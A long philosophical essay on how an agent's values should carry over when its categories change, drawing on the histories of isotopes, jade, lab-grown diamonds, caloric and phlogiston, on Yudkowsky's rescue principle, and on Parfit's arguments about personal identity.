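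Physicists have since largely settled on proper mass. Brown (2007), in *On the concept of mass in relativity*, attributes the decline of relativistic mass to published arguments about which definition is more logical and less confusing for beginners, and to standard practice in particle physics. These are good reasons for choosing a convention, but they don't show what Newtonians meant by "mass". The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in a passage quoted in *Meaning spaces*, seems to take a harsher view than Field. He argues that Newtonian mass is conserved while Einstein's can be converted into energy, so the word refers to different things in the two theories, even at low speeds.

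Field's rule can still help an agent that has several readings of "carbon". All three of the natural diamond's earlier scores (1,000, 989 and 946) are higher than that of a pure carbon-12 diamond with 900 interior atoms, so the agent can choose the natural one without settling what "carbon" means. If the pure diamond has 960 interior atoms, as before, it scores higher than the natural one on the strictest reading but lower on the other two. The agent could then take a weighted average of the scores. If it used only the first and strictest readings, it would prefer the natural diamond unless it gave the strictest reading more than about 74% of the weight. But Field's account does not determine the weights.

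### Stich's objection

Stephen Stich once argued that beliefs might not exist. In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), he concluded that this kind of argument has a gap, because the step from "our theory of Xs is badly wrong" to "there are no Xs" relies on a theory of how words refer to things.

On Lewis's view, a word refers to whatever fits the description associated with it, so if the theory behind that description is wrong enough, the word refers to nothing. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that many words instead refer through a causal history. On this view, "carbon" refers to the kind of stuff in the samples of charcoal and diamond that people first called carbon, even if every early theory about it was false. The same evidence could therefore support eliminating a category under one theory of reference and keeping it under the other.

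One reply is to look for a better theory of reference. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, notes that description theories have trouble explaining how terms keep referring when theories change, while critics accuse causal theories of making reference too easy. Demski's ghosts illustrate the second problem. If "ghost" refers to whatever caused the reports of ghosts, it may refer to draughts and bad dreams, and a person's wish to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy would then be a wish about draughts and bad dreams. Hao proposes a hybrid theory in which a term refers through a causal description. Once this description includes the relevant experimental conditions, it remains exactly true when the theory changes.

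Stich doubts that a better theory would settle the matter, because there are many ways to map words to things and it is unclear what would make one of them the correct account of reference. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, accepts that nothing seems to decide which of a theory's assumptions define its terms, but argues that this imprecision usually does no harm because the candidate definitions normally pick out the same thing. Before anyone knew of isotopes, a chemist could have defined carbon by its bonds or by how it burns without changing which atoms counted. Including weight in the definition could change which atoms count, as the five claims show.

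People can also avoid the question by describing the world without the disputed word. Two chemists who agree about every nucleus in a stone have little to argue about, even if only one of them calls it carbon. This works well for predictions, but an agent may have a goal that contains the word. If its programmers told it to maximise "diamond" and it must decide what the word refers to, choosing a theory of reference amounts to choosing a goal. Stich's objection is therefore more serious for such an agent than for a scientist.

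### Do composite objects exist?

Some philosophers would eliminate the category of diamonds even if chemistry had never changed. They accept that there are atoms but deny that atoms make up further objects such as stones and tables.

Peter Unger's *There Are No Ordinary Things* (1979) argues from vagueness. Carefully removing one atom from a stone never seems to turn it into something that isn't a stone, but after enough removals nothing is left. Unger concludes that there were never any stones. In *Material Beings* (1990), Peter van Inwagen argues that several things make up a further thing only when their activity constitutes a life, so living organisms exist but diamonds do not. Trenton Merricks, in *Objects and Persons* (2001), considers a baseball that breaks a window. Its atoms, acting together, already break the window, so the baseball itself would cause nothing further, and Merricks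 sees no good reason to believe it exists. He makes an exception for people because he thinks conscious beings cause things that their atoms alone do not.

Eliminating objects such as diamonds doesn't change what anyone should expect to see, because van Inwagen and Merricks can say that there are atoms "arranged diamondwise" wherever other people say that there is a diamond. Lewis rejects the elimination, comparing such objects to a picture formed by a grid of a million light and dark pixels. The picture is nothing over and above the pixels, but in his view it really exists.

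The grid allows 2^1,000,000 images. A property of images can include or exclude each one, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) properties. Most are too complicated for anyone to name or think about. Lewis infers that the features people can recognise must have some kind of simplicity.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) bases a test for what is real on this kind of simplicity. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. One example is a picture of 900 dots forming black and white bars, with some of the dots flipped at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If 1% of the dots are flipped, one can describe the bars in a few words and list the exceptions in about 73 bits. With 10% flipped, the exceptions take about 422 bits. With 50% flipped, they take the full 900 bits, so describing the bars no longer saves anything and there is no pattern left.

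Diamond easily passes this test. If each coordinate takes 10 bits, listing the positions of 1,000 atoms takes 30,000 bits, whereas describing the position, orientation, size and spacing of the crystal lattice takes perhaps 100 or 200 bits. The atoms vibrate slightly around their lattice positions, but the pattern can tolerate some noise. The shorter description also supports predictions, such as where the next layer of atoms will be. Gładziejewski (2025) explains in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image* that Dennett applies the idea to the everyday world in general.

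The test is less useful for choosing between "carbon" and "carbon-12". Recording which atoms are carbon-13 takes only about 87 more bits for the whole diamond. Both categories pass, because an agent predicting hardness can ignore this information but one studying nuclei needs it. Dennett accepts such results and allows that two people can find different patterns in the same data without either being mistaken. McAllister, a philosopher of science, makes the related point that data contain many patterns, which raises the question of how to tell which ones correspond to something in the world.

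*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, under which a physical system contains a pattern only if a short program can interpret the system as having it. In effect, this limits how complicated the translation map φ can be. An agent could interpret any pile of sand as a diamond with a complicated enough map, but that map would need a long list of special cases, so the limit would exclude it. The limit would allow both "nucleus with six protons" and "nucleus with six protons and six neutrons", which are about equally short.

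### Atoms arranged diamondwise

If eliminativists are right that composite objects don't exist, an agent that wants diamond should usually act as before. Arbital's measure counts atoms and doesn't require a diamond to exist as an additional object, so the scores stay the same.

Even an agent that values only the composite object has a reason to continue unless it is certain that composite objects don't exist. Let p be the probability that atoms arranged diamondwise make up a diamond. A plan that arranges 1,000 atoms has an expected score of 1,000p and a plan that arranges 900 has an expected score of 900p, so the first is better whenever p is above zero. AIXI-atomic went wrong because the best actions in the worlds where its category applied differed from the best actions in the world it was probably in. Here the same action is best whether or not composite objects exist.

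The agent does have to be careful if its goal is a number of diamonds rather than an amount of diamond. Unger's *The Problem of the Many* (1980) points out that an ordinary object has no sharp boundary. If ten surface atoms are borderline parts of a stone, there are 2^10, or 1,024, slightly different sets of atoms that could equally well be the stone. An agent that counted every set of atoms arranged diamondwise would count this one stone as 1,024 diamonds. It needs a rule that counts heavily overlapping sets as one diamond.

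Persons are a harder case, because van Inwagen and Merricks think that persons exist, while Unger's argument would eliminate them too. Someone who values persons may also care whether a person exists in addition to the atoms, but hardly anyone has that concern about diamonds.

Replacing "diamond" with "atoms arranged diamondwise" also leaves the earlier choice about isotopes unresolved. The agent still has to decide whether an arrangement that includes carbon-13 is diamondwise, and eliminativists have no more guidance on this than anyone else.

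## Scientific categories that were dropped, kept or split

In the 1910s, chemists had to decide how to classify isotopes. Until then, they had treated an element as a substance that no chemical process could break down, and assumed that all its atoms weighed the same. But the British chemist Frederick Soddy found radioactive substances that he couldn't separate chemically, even though their atomic weights differed. In 1913 he named them isotopes, from the Greek for "same place", because they shared a position in the periodic table. The following year, Theodore Richards and Max Lembert measured an atomic weight of 206.40 for lead from a uranium ore, compared with 207.15 for ordinary lead.

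Around the same time, the physicist Henry Moseley showed how to calculate the charge of an atom's nucleus from its X-rays. Chemists could now define an element by atomic weight or by nuclear charge. Kasimir Fajans wanted to count isotopes as different elements, while Friedrich Paneth wanted to count them as one if chemists couldn't separate them once mixed. Paneth and George de Hevesy supported this view by showing that electrodes made from different isotopes gave the same voltage, as far as they could measure. In 1923 the International Committee on Chemical Elements adopted the definition by nuclear charge.

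Carbon-14 shows why it mattered whether chemists defined elements by atomic weight or by nuclear charge. Its atoms weigh almost the same as those of ordinary nitrogen (the difference is about one part in 80,000), but they have the nuclear charge of carbon.

| Property that defines an element | Carbon-12 | Carbon-14 | Nitrogen-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear charge | element A | element A | element B |
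| Atomic weight | element A | element B | element B |
| Both | element A | element B | element C |

In 1923, an international committee defined chemical elements by their nuclear charge. This rule made carbon-14 a form of carbon before anyone had observed it. The rule suited chemists because the nuclear charge determines how many electrons an atom has, and the electrons determine nearly all of its chemistry. If the committee had used atomic weight instead, tin would have become ten elements with almost identical chemistry.

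The philosopher Joseph LaPorte argues in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004) that the earlier use of names such as "carbon" had not settled whether they picked out elements by nuclear charge, so chemists decided this rather than discovered it. The philosopher of chemistry Robin Hendry disagrees. He thinks chemists had always used these names to keep track of chemical behaviour, so the names had picked out elements by nuclear charge all along.

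Hydrogen is a difficult case for Hendry. In 1931 Harold Urey and his colleagues discovered deuterium, which is about twice as heavy as ordinary hydrogen. Chemists could separate the two by electrolysis, and water made with deuterium freezes at 3.8 °C. Soddy refused to call deuterium an isotope because he had defined isotopes as chemically inseparable. Most chemists continued to define elements by nuclear charge and accepted that isotopes of the same element can differ in their chemistry.

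People with other purposes may have good reasons to split an element into its isotopes. Diamond enriched in carbon-12, for example, conducts heat about 50% better than natural diamond at room temperature, so an engineer who wants diamond for cooling electronics has a reason to care about isotopes that a jeweller lacks.

### Jade

The word "jade" covers two minerals, nephrite (a silicate of calcium, magnesium and iron) and jadeite (a silicate of sodium and aluminium). Chinese carvers had worked nephrite for thousands of years before jadeite began to arrive from Burma in large quantities in the eighteenth century. In 1863 the French mineralogist Alexis Damour showed by chemical analysis that the two were different minerals. People could then have reserved the word "jade" for nephrite, stopped using it, or kept it for both. Mineralogists now use the two mineral names, but jewellers still sell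 both as jade.

LaPorte compares this history with Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Putnam thinks that people who learned its composition would conclude that it had never been water. But Chinese carvers came to accept jadeite as jade even though they noticed that it differed from the stone they knew. In LaPorte's view, they could just as well have rejected it as an imitation, and neither choice would have been a mistake about what "jade" had meant.

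If "jade" had always meant any hard, tough stone with a certain look, then jadeite qualified from the start, and learning the chemical composition couldn't settle what counts as jade. Ruby and sapphire show the opposite pattern, since both are the mineral corundum but jewellers kept two names because the colours differ.

### Natural and laboratory-grown diamonds

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from deceptive marketing, had defined a diamond since 1956 as a "natural mineral" consisting essentially of crystallised carbon. The FTC's *Guides for the Jewelry, Precious Metals, and Pewter Industries* (2018) removed the word "natural" because stones made in laboratories have essentially the same optical, physical and chemical properties as mined ones. According to Rapaport's *Lab Grown Diamonds Are Diamonds Says FTC*, the manufacturer Diamond Foundry had argued that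 a diamond doesn't have to come from the earth.

The FTC seems to have kept this category based on composition, but it didn't apply the same reasoning to other gems. Under its current guides, it is still deceptive to sell a laboratory-grown ruby simply as a "ruby", even if it has the same properties as a mined one. The guides' definition of "pearl" excludes any pearl whose formation humans caused. The guides are not binding law, but the FTC can act against deceptive sellers.

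Even for diamonds, sellers have to make the origin clear. Sara Yood, who heads the Jewelers Vigilance Committee, a legal-compliance trade association, says in National Jeweler's *8 Key Changes the FTC Made to the Jewelry Guides* (2018) that "diamond" without a qualifier still means a natural diamond. According to the article, updated in September 2026, the international jewellery confederation CIBJO has chosen "synthetic" as the only term for laboratory-grown stones. The FTC agrees with CIBJO about the chemistry, but had dropped that word from its recommended terms because it could confuse consumers.

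Buyers also pay much more for natural diamonds than for laboratory-grown ones. A natural one-carat diamond costs $3,898 on average, according to the Financial Express article *Why diamond prices crashed 51%*. News Anyway's *Natural Diamond Market Split Deepens as Lab-Grown Stones Reshape Demand* (2026) gives an average of $845 for a round, unbranded laboratory-grown stone of the same weight in early 2025. The Indian Express article *Diamond prices fall to lowest levels this two decades* reports that laboratory-grown prices have fallen 29.9% since March 2025, which would bring that stone to about $590. These figures come from different datasets, so the comparison is rough. But an agent with Arbital's goal, under which only suitably bonded carbon atoms count, would get six or seven times as much diamond for its money by buying laboratory-grown stones.

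Some people who pay more for a natural stone presumably value its rarity or history, which a description of its present atoms would not include. Others prefer laboratory-grown stones. In a survey of couples that News Anyway cites, laboratory-grown stones made up 61% of engagement ring purchases in 2025, and about 40% of buyers said it was important that their stone was laboratory-grown.

The split has also affected natural diamonds, whose prices have fallen. Analysts attribute the fall partly to competition from laboratory-grown stones and partly to excess supply. Buyers who decided that only natural stones were real diamonds could keep that definition, but doing so didn't stop prices from falling. *Diamonds may not be forever, at least in value terms* (Randall, 2026) describes a once-unified market that is dividing into two, with mid-range natural stones the most exposed.

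### Heat, temperature and caloric

Antoine Lavoisier and many other scientists believed that caloric, an invisible, weightless fluid, caused heat. They thought that it flowed from hot bodies to cold ones and that nothing could create or destroy it. Unlike the stones called jade or diamond, caloric was open to doubt about whether it existed at all.

In the 1760s Joseph Black found that melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat without getting any warmer. The heat that melts a gram of ice at 0 °C would warm a gram of water by about 80 °C. Black therefore split the older idea of heat into two: the quantity of heat in a body and its temperature. Caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid, explained his result by saying that some of the fluid combined with the ice and no longer affected the thermometer.

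Friction was hard to explain if heat was a fluid that could not be created. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that he had boiled water with the heat from boring a cannon with a blunt drill, and that the supply of heat seemed to have no limit. In the 1840s James Joule showed that a given amount of mechanical work always produces the same amount of heat. Since work can produce heat, heat could not be such a fluid, and physicists came to explain it by the motion of molecules.

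Scientists could have kept the word "caloric" for either of two quantities in thermodynamics. One was energy, which fits experiments where heat passes from one body to another and does no work. The other was entropy, which the physicist Hugh Callendar proposed in 1911 as the modern counterpart of caloric in Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. Carnot thought caloric drives an engine as water drives a mill, by passing through it without being used up.

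Suppose an ideal engine takes in 1,000 joules of heat at 500 kelvin, does 400 joules of work and releases 600 joules of heat at 300 kelvin. Less heat comes out than went in, but the entropy transferred (heat divided by temperature) is 2 joules per kelvin both going in (1,000/500) and coming out (600/300). At least in an ideal engine, entropy is therefore a better match than heat for Carnot's caloric, which was supposed to be conserved. But friction creates entropy, so neither heat nor entropy has every property that the old theory attributed to caloric.

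Physicists dropped "caloric" but kept "heat" and "temperature", although they had once believed that heat, like caloric, was conserved. One likely reason is that people could recognise hot things and use thermometers without any theory of fluids, whereas Lavoisier and his colleagues had coined "caloric" to name the cause of heat.

Whether a word survives is a poor measure of how much a theory has changed. In *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, Myrvold (2019) imagines that physicists had kept the terms "caloric" and "ether". He argues that keeping a term can hide a radical change and that abandoning one can hide continuity.

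### Phlogiston

In the eighteenth century, most chemists explained burning by a substance called phlogiston. They believed that wood and charcoal release it when they burn, and that metals release it when they turn into a powdery calx, as iron does when it rusts. They thought that heating the calx with charcoal restores the phlogiston and so turns the calx back into metal. Lavoisier instead explained burning as the absorption of oxygen from the air. His best evidence was that the products of burning, taken together, weigh more than the original fuel or metal.

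Chemists could drop phlogiston, or they could accept that burning absorbs something and maintain that it also releases phlogiston. Richard Kirwan tried the second option. He proposed that a calx contains water or "fixed air" (carbon dioxide), but experiments showed that a calx without carbon impurities yields no fixed air, and he eventually gave up. The philosopher Philip Kitcher uses this as an example of how the evidence came to favour Lavoisier in the 1780s.

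Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, objects that Kitcher leaves out the best version of the theory, which Henry Cavendish published in 1784. Cavendish held that oxygen was water deprived of phlogiston. Let W stand for water, F for phlogiston and B for a body that burns. On his view oxygen is W − F, so a body that absorbs oxygen becomes

B + (W − F) = (B − F) + W.

The right-hand side describes a body that has lost its phlogiston and gained water. The two descriptions always give the same total weight, so weighing the products couldn't show which was correct. Cavendish recognised that it would be hard to decide between them by experiment, and kept phlogiston because it explained the phenomena at least as well as Lavoisier's theory.

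Chang also compares the two theories' mistakes. Lavoisier thought all acids contain oxygen, but hydrochloric acid doesn't. He thought the heat of a fire comes from caloric stored in oxygen gas, but gunpowder burns without oxygen gas because its oxygen is in a solid. Chang concludes that it is hard to say which theory fitted the evidence worse, and finds that chemists switched to Lavoisier's theory more slowly and less unanimously than is usually claimed. In a review of Chang's work, Gordin reports that Chang sees no good reason for abandoning phlogiston, whether by eighteenth-century standards or by ours.

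Chang makes a strong case that the evidence available in 1784 didn't force chemists to eliminate phlogiston. The case for keeping it today is weaker, because the term doesn't correspond to any single thing. Hydrogen fits some of the old uses, but pure carbon burns without releasing any. Electrons are a closer match, because a metal loses electrons to oxygen when it forms a calx. Hricko argues, however, that although "phlogiston" sometimes referred to hydrogen, it is anachronistic to say it ever referred to free electrons. He ties a term's meaning to the operations scientists carried out, and eighteenth-century chemists collected hydrogen in their laboratories.

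Kitcher thinks the terms of phlogiston theory sometimes referred to real things. His example is "dephlogisticated air", Joseph Priestley's name for oxygen. The term referred to oxygen when Priestley used it for the gas he had collected and breathed, but to nothing when he used it to mean air with its phlogiston removed. A difficulty for Kitcher is that Priestley usually meant both at once, since he believed the gas he had breathed was air without phlogiston.

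Lewowicz (2009), in *The Purloined Referent*, argues that "phlogiston" had always referred to the matter of fire, and that Lavoisier only renamed this matter "caloric". If so, chemists who dropped "phlogiston" partly kept the category under a new name, and it was eliminated only later, when physicists gave up caloric.

An agent whose goal was to restore phlogiston to calxes could keep nearly all of its plans under any of these views, because heating a calx with charcoal still produces metal. The agent would have a problem only if it valued phlogiston itself. *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) argues that phlogiston theory was partly right about the causal structure of the world. Burning, rusting and breathing are related processes, and smelting reverses what happens when a metal forms a calx.

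### Which cases to count

*A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) lists twelve theories that were successful in their time but had central terms that scientists now believe referred to nothing. The list includes phlogiston and caloric, along with the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine and the optical aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Experiments confirmed the aether theory's surprising prediction of a bright spot in the centre of a disc's shadow.

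Laudan uses these cases against philosophers who infer from a theory's success that its central terms refer to real things. He adds that theories about real things can fail for a long time. William Prout proposed in 1815 that all atoms are built from hydrogen atoms, but chlorine has an atomic weight of about 35.5, which isn't a whole number of hydrogens. Isotopes later explained the fraction, since natural chlorine is about three-quarters chlorine-35 and one-quarter chlorine-37. An agent therefore can't infer from its current model's good predictions that its categories will survive, or from a theory's failures that the theory's categories are empty.

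Defenders of the inference sometimes restrict it to "mature" sciences. Laudan replies that they generally define a mature science as one whose new theories preserve the old ones as limiting cases, which makes the claim true by definition. An agent would have a similar problem if it trusted only its mature categories but could not identify them before the next revision.

However, Laudan's list can't show how often categories disappear, because he chose only theories that had been abandoned. Someone else could list twelve survivors, such as atoms, genes and electrons. Estimating the chance that a category will survive would require a sample of old categories chosen without regard to their fate, and agreement on which ones had survived. The disputes over phlogiston show how hard it can be to agree. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, examines a similar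 dispute over caloric and argues that basic standards of historical accuracy can help settle it. These standards can correct a misleading account of what Lavoisier believed, but they don't determine how much of his theory has to survive before caloric counts as retained.

Many of Laudan's examples also aren't refinements. Astronomers concluded that the crystalline spheres didn't exist, rather than discovering what they were made of. Scientists did learn more about what familiar things are made of in the cases of isotopes and jade, and the old words survived. These cases might suggest that refinement favours retention, but they may be unrepresentative, because cases in which a familiar word survived are useful to philosophers arguing about what the word meant.

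A category's survival does not prove that scientists were right to keep it. Chang (2011), in *The Persistence of Epistemic Objects Through Scientific Change*, argues that scientists have often been careless about which objects to keep and which to eliminate, and that historians and philosophers have accepted their decisions too readily. This carelessness probably did chemists little harm, because hardly anyone wanted phlogiston or caloric for its own sake. A chemist who gave up phlogiston still wanted iron from the furnace, and could judge the new theory by whether it helped to produce iron. An agent whose final goal is diamond, however, has no further aim by which to judge a new definition of diamond.

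## Whether value should pass to what a valued thing turns out to be

If an agent has no further aim by which to judge a new definition of diamond, it could follow a general rule for carrying its values over to a refined model. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, an agent should by default feel about Y as it felt about X, though other considerations can override this. This *rescue* principle is not meant to predict what agents will actually value.

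Yudkowsky thinks a new theory of what things consist of should leave most of a person's values as they were. He models this on a rule in science, by which a new theory of astronomy has to explain why the Sun appears to rise and set, however strange the theory is otherwise.

### Warmth and molecular motion

In Arbital's main example, people value warmth for its own sake. They want the world around them to be warm, not just to feel warm themselves. Scientists then propose that heat is the disordered motion of particles. One person imagines particles bouncing faster and faster, feels no warmth at the thought, and rejects the theory, which scientists later prove.

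Someone who values warmth and learns that the universe contains only particles could despair, because no single particle is warm. Or she could conclude that warmth was always real and consists of moving particles. She could then keep valuing warmth, because a hot bath would still contain exactly what she wanted.

Yudkowsky argues for it by separating a fact from a judgement. That heat consists of moving particles is a fact. He thinks "There is really no such thing as heat" expresses a judgement, although it sounds like a fact. The judgement is that only basic things can be valuable, which physics doesn't support. He also explains why she feels nothing about the particles. Human emotions respond to the picture of the world that the brain forms by itself, in which warmth is a simple quality. People learn about particles later, and no emotion comes with the new picture. He therefore recommends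 that people deliberately imagine warmth whenever they imagine fast particles.

In Yudkowsky's view, value should pass from a thing to its parts, even when it is hard to see how the parts make up the thing. This need not be self-deception, since nobody thinks that being made of threads makes socks an illusion. It is easy to see how threads make up a sock, and fairly easy to see how particles make up heat, because fast particles pass on speed when they hit slower ones. It is much harder to see how neurons make up happiness, so a rule linking the two can feel arbitrary.

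He also suggests asking what someone would value if they had always known the truth and nobody had ever told them to be upset about it. A person who grew up knowing what heat is would presumably still prefer warm summers to cold winters. The test is less helpful when the answer depends on upbringing. Children of butchers and children of vegetarians can learn the same facts about animal brains and come to value animals differently. The heat example is open to a complaint made in *Ontological Crises* (2018), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, that writers on this subject usually pick examples where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis.

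### Three agents

Arbital compares three agents that might result from the discovery that heat is molecular motion. The first is confused about what to do with its feelings about warmth and wants to resolve the conflict. The second has erased those feelings and doesn't want them back. The third values molecular motion just as people used to value warmth.

A small example shows that the agent without feelings about warmth and the agent that values molecular motion are both stable. Suppose each has ten units of effort to spend on warmth or music, and both value music at 2 per unit. The agent that values molecular motion values warmth at 3 per unit, so it spends all its effort on warmth. The other values warmth at 0, so it spends all its effort on music. Each then considers whether to change into the other.

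| Values used to judge | Outcome if the agent doesn't value warmth | Outcome if the agent values warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Those of the agent that doesn't value warmth | 20 | 0 |
| Those of the agent that values warmth | 20 | 30 |

Each agent does better by its own values if it stays as it is. The confused agent can't use the table, because it hasn't decided which row applies to it. Wanting to be coherent doesn't help it decide either, since it would be coherent in both cases.

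Yudkowsky therefore appeals to the confused agent's intuitions. He thinks it isn't sensible to end up as an agent that values nothing. In the example, the agent would still value music if it gave up warmth. But music is also made of parts, so an agent that gave up warmth because it isn't basic would have to give up music for the same reason. The appeal is strong against the principle that only basic things matter, but much weaker against someone with a particular reason to stop caring about warmth.

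The rescue principle uses the word "should", whose meaning may also need to be rescued. Some people think of rightness as an irreducible property that would compel any intelligent agent who knew about it. If there is no such property, they have to decide what "should" means before they can apply a rule about what they should value. Yudkowsky grants that one could call his argument circular, but says one could equally call it self-consistent. Self-consistency is only modest support for the argument, because the agent that erased its feelings about warmth is self-consistent too.

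### One value, two things

The principle is harder to apply if people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as a single thing. Chillies contain capsaicin, which activates a nerve receptor that also responds to high temperatures, but they don't make anything hotter. By default, the old value would pass to both kinds of heat. People's choices would then stay the same at first, because they already valued both.

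She might also decide that the discovery gives her a reason to care about only one of them. Arbital allows this but doesn't specify which considerations should matter. The diamond-making agent is in the same position with carbon-12 and carbon-13. The default is to count both, but that doesn't show that counting only carbon-12 is a mistake.

### Values that depend on a false theory

Suppose a person came to believe that heat was a fluid, caloric, and that this fluid made warm things good. After learning that caloric doesn't exist, she could stop valuing warmth or transfer her feelings to whatever most resembles the fluid, which Arbital suggests might be electricity. Neither option is attractive. Arbital adds that she could instead go back to the feelings about warmth she had before adopting the theory and connect those to molecular motion.

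The same options are open to someone who believes that goodness is whatever God wants and then stops believing in God. He can mourn a loss that nothing will make up for. He can look for the nearest thing to a god and obey that. Or he can drop the theory and return to the feelings about right and wrong he had before he adopted it. An agent that had fully adopted any one of these responses would want to keep it. Yudkowsky expects someone who is still undecided will usually prefer to return to the earlier feelings.

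An agent can return to an earlier attitude only if it had one. An example on Arbital describes aliens who are born feeling that they should obey an all-knowing Hive Queen, then discover that she doesn't know everything. They have no attitude from before the mistake, but they might accept orders from queens who know a lot, or try to build a queen who knows more.

Some explicit theories don't depend on a false belief. In another example, Alice believes in private property and then learns that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. She could rework her views on ownership from scratch, or she could keep her theory and say that she owns a changing set of atoms. Since no factual mistake led her to the theory, she may see no reason to start again.

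Yudkowsky leaves open how much explicit moral theory to keep. He considers keeping theories unless that would take an enormous stretch, keeping only those that people reached by sound reasoning, and keeping only feelings that came before any theory. One argument for starting from feelings is that most explicit moral theories are incoherent, evil or both. An argument against it is that some of the best moral ideas may have arisen partly from factual mistakes. For example, Christian beliefs about souls helped cause the movement against slavery. A reformer who lost those beliefs and went back to early childhood feelings might stop opposing slavery.

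In the online discussion of Wentworth's essay on the pointers problem, one participant lists four responses open to the person in Demski's ghost example. The person could likewise drop the values that depended on dead ancestors, keep them for their own sake, review them and change those that ancestor worship had distorted, or value all the same things under a more abstract idea of making ancestors happy that doesn't require the ancestors to exist. The fourth response amounts to looking for a substitute, while the third is closer to going back. Someone who kept the values for their own sake and someone who adopted the abstract idea might behave the same way for years, until they had to decide whether to break a promise to a person who had died.

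Another participant sees no crisis, because a person can want ghosts to be happy, if any exist, without believing in them. This preserves the wish, but an agent with such a wish and few others could end up like AIXI-atomic, choosing its actions for their effects in worlds it considers almost impossible. It also doesn't settle whether the person should still value honesty, which they had valued only for the ancestors' sake.

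### What a person consists of

Under the rescue principle, a thing's value passes to its parts. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that, for persons, we should first ask whether the parts matter in themselves. His paper *The Unimportance of Identity* begins with an imagined machine on Earth that destroys his body while recording the state of every cell. A machine on Mars then builds an exact copy, who remembers Parfit's life. Some people think that Parfit would wake up on Mars, while others think that he would die and a replica would take his place.

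Parfit assumes that there are no souls. He thinks a person's existence just consists in the existence of a body and a series of thoughts, experiences and other events. He still thinks that persons exist, which some Buddhist texts deny, and that a person is not simply a body. He compares persons to bronze statues. Melting a statue destroys it but not the bronze, so the two are distinct, yet the statue is nothing over and above the bronze. He thinks it is sometimes right to eliminate a category, as with witches, who never existed, though women were persecuted as witches. But nations exist even though they consist of people living together on a territory, and he treats persons in the same way.

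Parfit then imagines an operation that replaces some of his cells with exact duplicates. He survives if it replaces none, but many people would say he doesn't if it replaces all of them at once. If both answers are right, and every case must have one answer or the other, then at some percentage a few more cells make the difference between life and death. Nobody could find that percentage, because whoever woke up would always believe he was Parfit. Parfit concludes that in some of these cases "Will it be me?" has no answer. Someone who knows which cells the surgeons will replace already knows everything that will happen and only has to choose how to describe it, as when someone replaces half the components of an audio system and asks whether it is still the same system.

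From this he argues:

1. Personal identity just consists in certain other facts.
2. If one fact just consists in others, only those others can have rational or moral importance.
3. Therefore, personal identity can't be important, though some of the facts it consists in may be.

One of Parfit's examples is a patient whose brain cells all have a fatal defect. Surgeons could replace a hundredth of the brain in each of a hundred operations, or they could remove all the old cells and then insert all the new ones. If a person survives only as long as enough of the same brain does, the patient survives the first procedure but not the second. Yet both procedures end with the same new cells in place and differ only in the order of the steps. Parfit thinks the order can't matter in itself, so it can't matter that the patient "ceases to exist" in the second procedure.

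People who define survival in different ways would disagree about several of his cases.

| Case | Same body | Enough of the same brain | Same psychology, whatever the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head joined to a twin's body | dies | survives | survives |
| Brain cells replaced in a hundred steps | survives | survives | survives |
| Brain cells replaced all at once | survives | dies | survives |
| Copy on Mars, original destroyed | dies | dies | survives |
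| Each half of the brain put in a new body | no single survivor | no single survivor | no single survivor |

In the last row, two people wake up, each with half of Parfit's brain and all of his memories. They can't both be Parfit, because they are two people and he was one. But if only one half had survived the operation, most people would say that he had survived with it, and his relation to that half would have been the same. Parfit infers that this relation is what matters. He compares it to a community where children without siblings suffer psychological harm, so parents think it vital that every child has a twin. If triplets are born, the parents have no reason to worry, because having at least one sibling is enough to prevent the harm.

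Parfit in effect divides survival into two relations, identity and psychological continuity. A person can be identical to only one future person but psychologically continuous with several. In ordinary life the two relations occur together, so nobody had to say which one they valued.

### Johnston's reply

The philosopher Mark Johnston calls Parfit's reasoning an Argument from Below and answers with an Argument from Above, according to which lower-level facts that don't matter in themselves can still matter because they make up something that does. Parfit tests both arguments on a patient who will never regain consciousness but whose heart is still beating. Arguing from below, he concludes that if the heartbeat does no one any good, it doesn't matter that the patient is still alive. Arguing from above, one would say that it is good to be alive, so it is good that the heart keeps beating.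 Parfit finds the first argument more plausible.

Johnston's reasoning is close to the rescue principle, under which molecular motion becomes valuable because warmth was. The person who despairs about heat argues that heat is only moving particles and moving particles don't matter, so heat doesn't matter. Parfit reasons in much the same way. Johnston objects that if everything is physical, all facts consist in facts about fundamental particles. No particle's movement matters in itself, so by Parfit's second premise nothing would matter. Johnston therefore rejects the argument rather than accepting nihilism.

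Parfit replies that he meant a closer relation than the one between persons and particles. Someone who knows that several trees are growing together on a hill, and knows what "copse" means, can work out that there is a copse on the hill, and in doing so learns only about the word. In his view, the facts about bodies and psychology determine the facts about persons in the same way. But someone who knew how every particle in a body moved, and understood the concept of a person, couldn't work out all the relevant facts about that person.

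This reply also limits his conflict with the rescue principle. Nobody could have worked out what heat is just by understanding the word, so his argument doesn't show that heat is unimportant. But the limit may be hard to maintain for an agent whose concepts change. Once the agent defines heat as molecular motion, it can work out the facts about heat from the facts about molecules, much as Parfit can work out that there is a copse. It would be odd if heat stopped mattering because the agent had redefined it.

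Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, defends the argument from above with an example about pain. Suppose pain turns out to be the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres. A-delta fibres are similar but slightly thicker because of their myelin coating. Nobody thinks a fibre's coating matters in itself, but after such a discovery people would conclude that the coating mattered, because only the uncoated fibres produced pain. Kowalczyk claims only that Parfit needs a further reason for ruling out the argument from above, not that the argument always succeeds.

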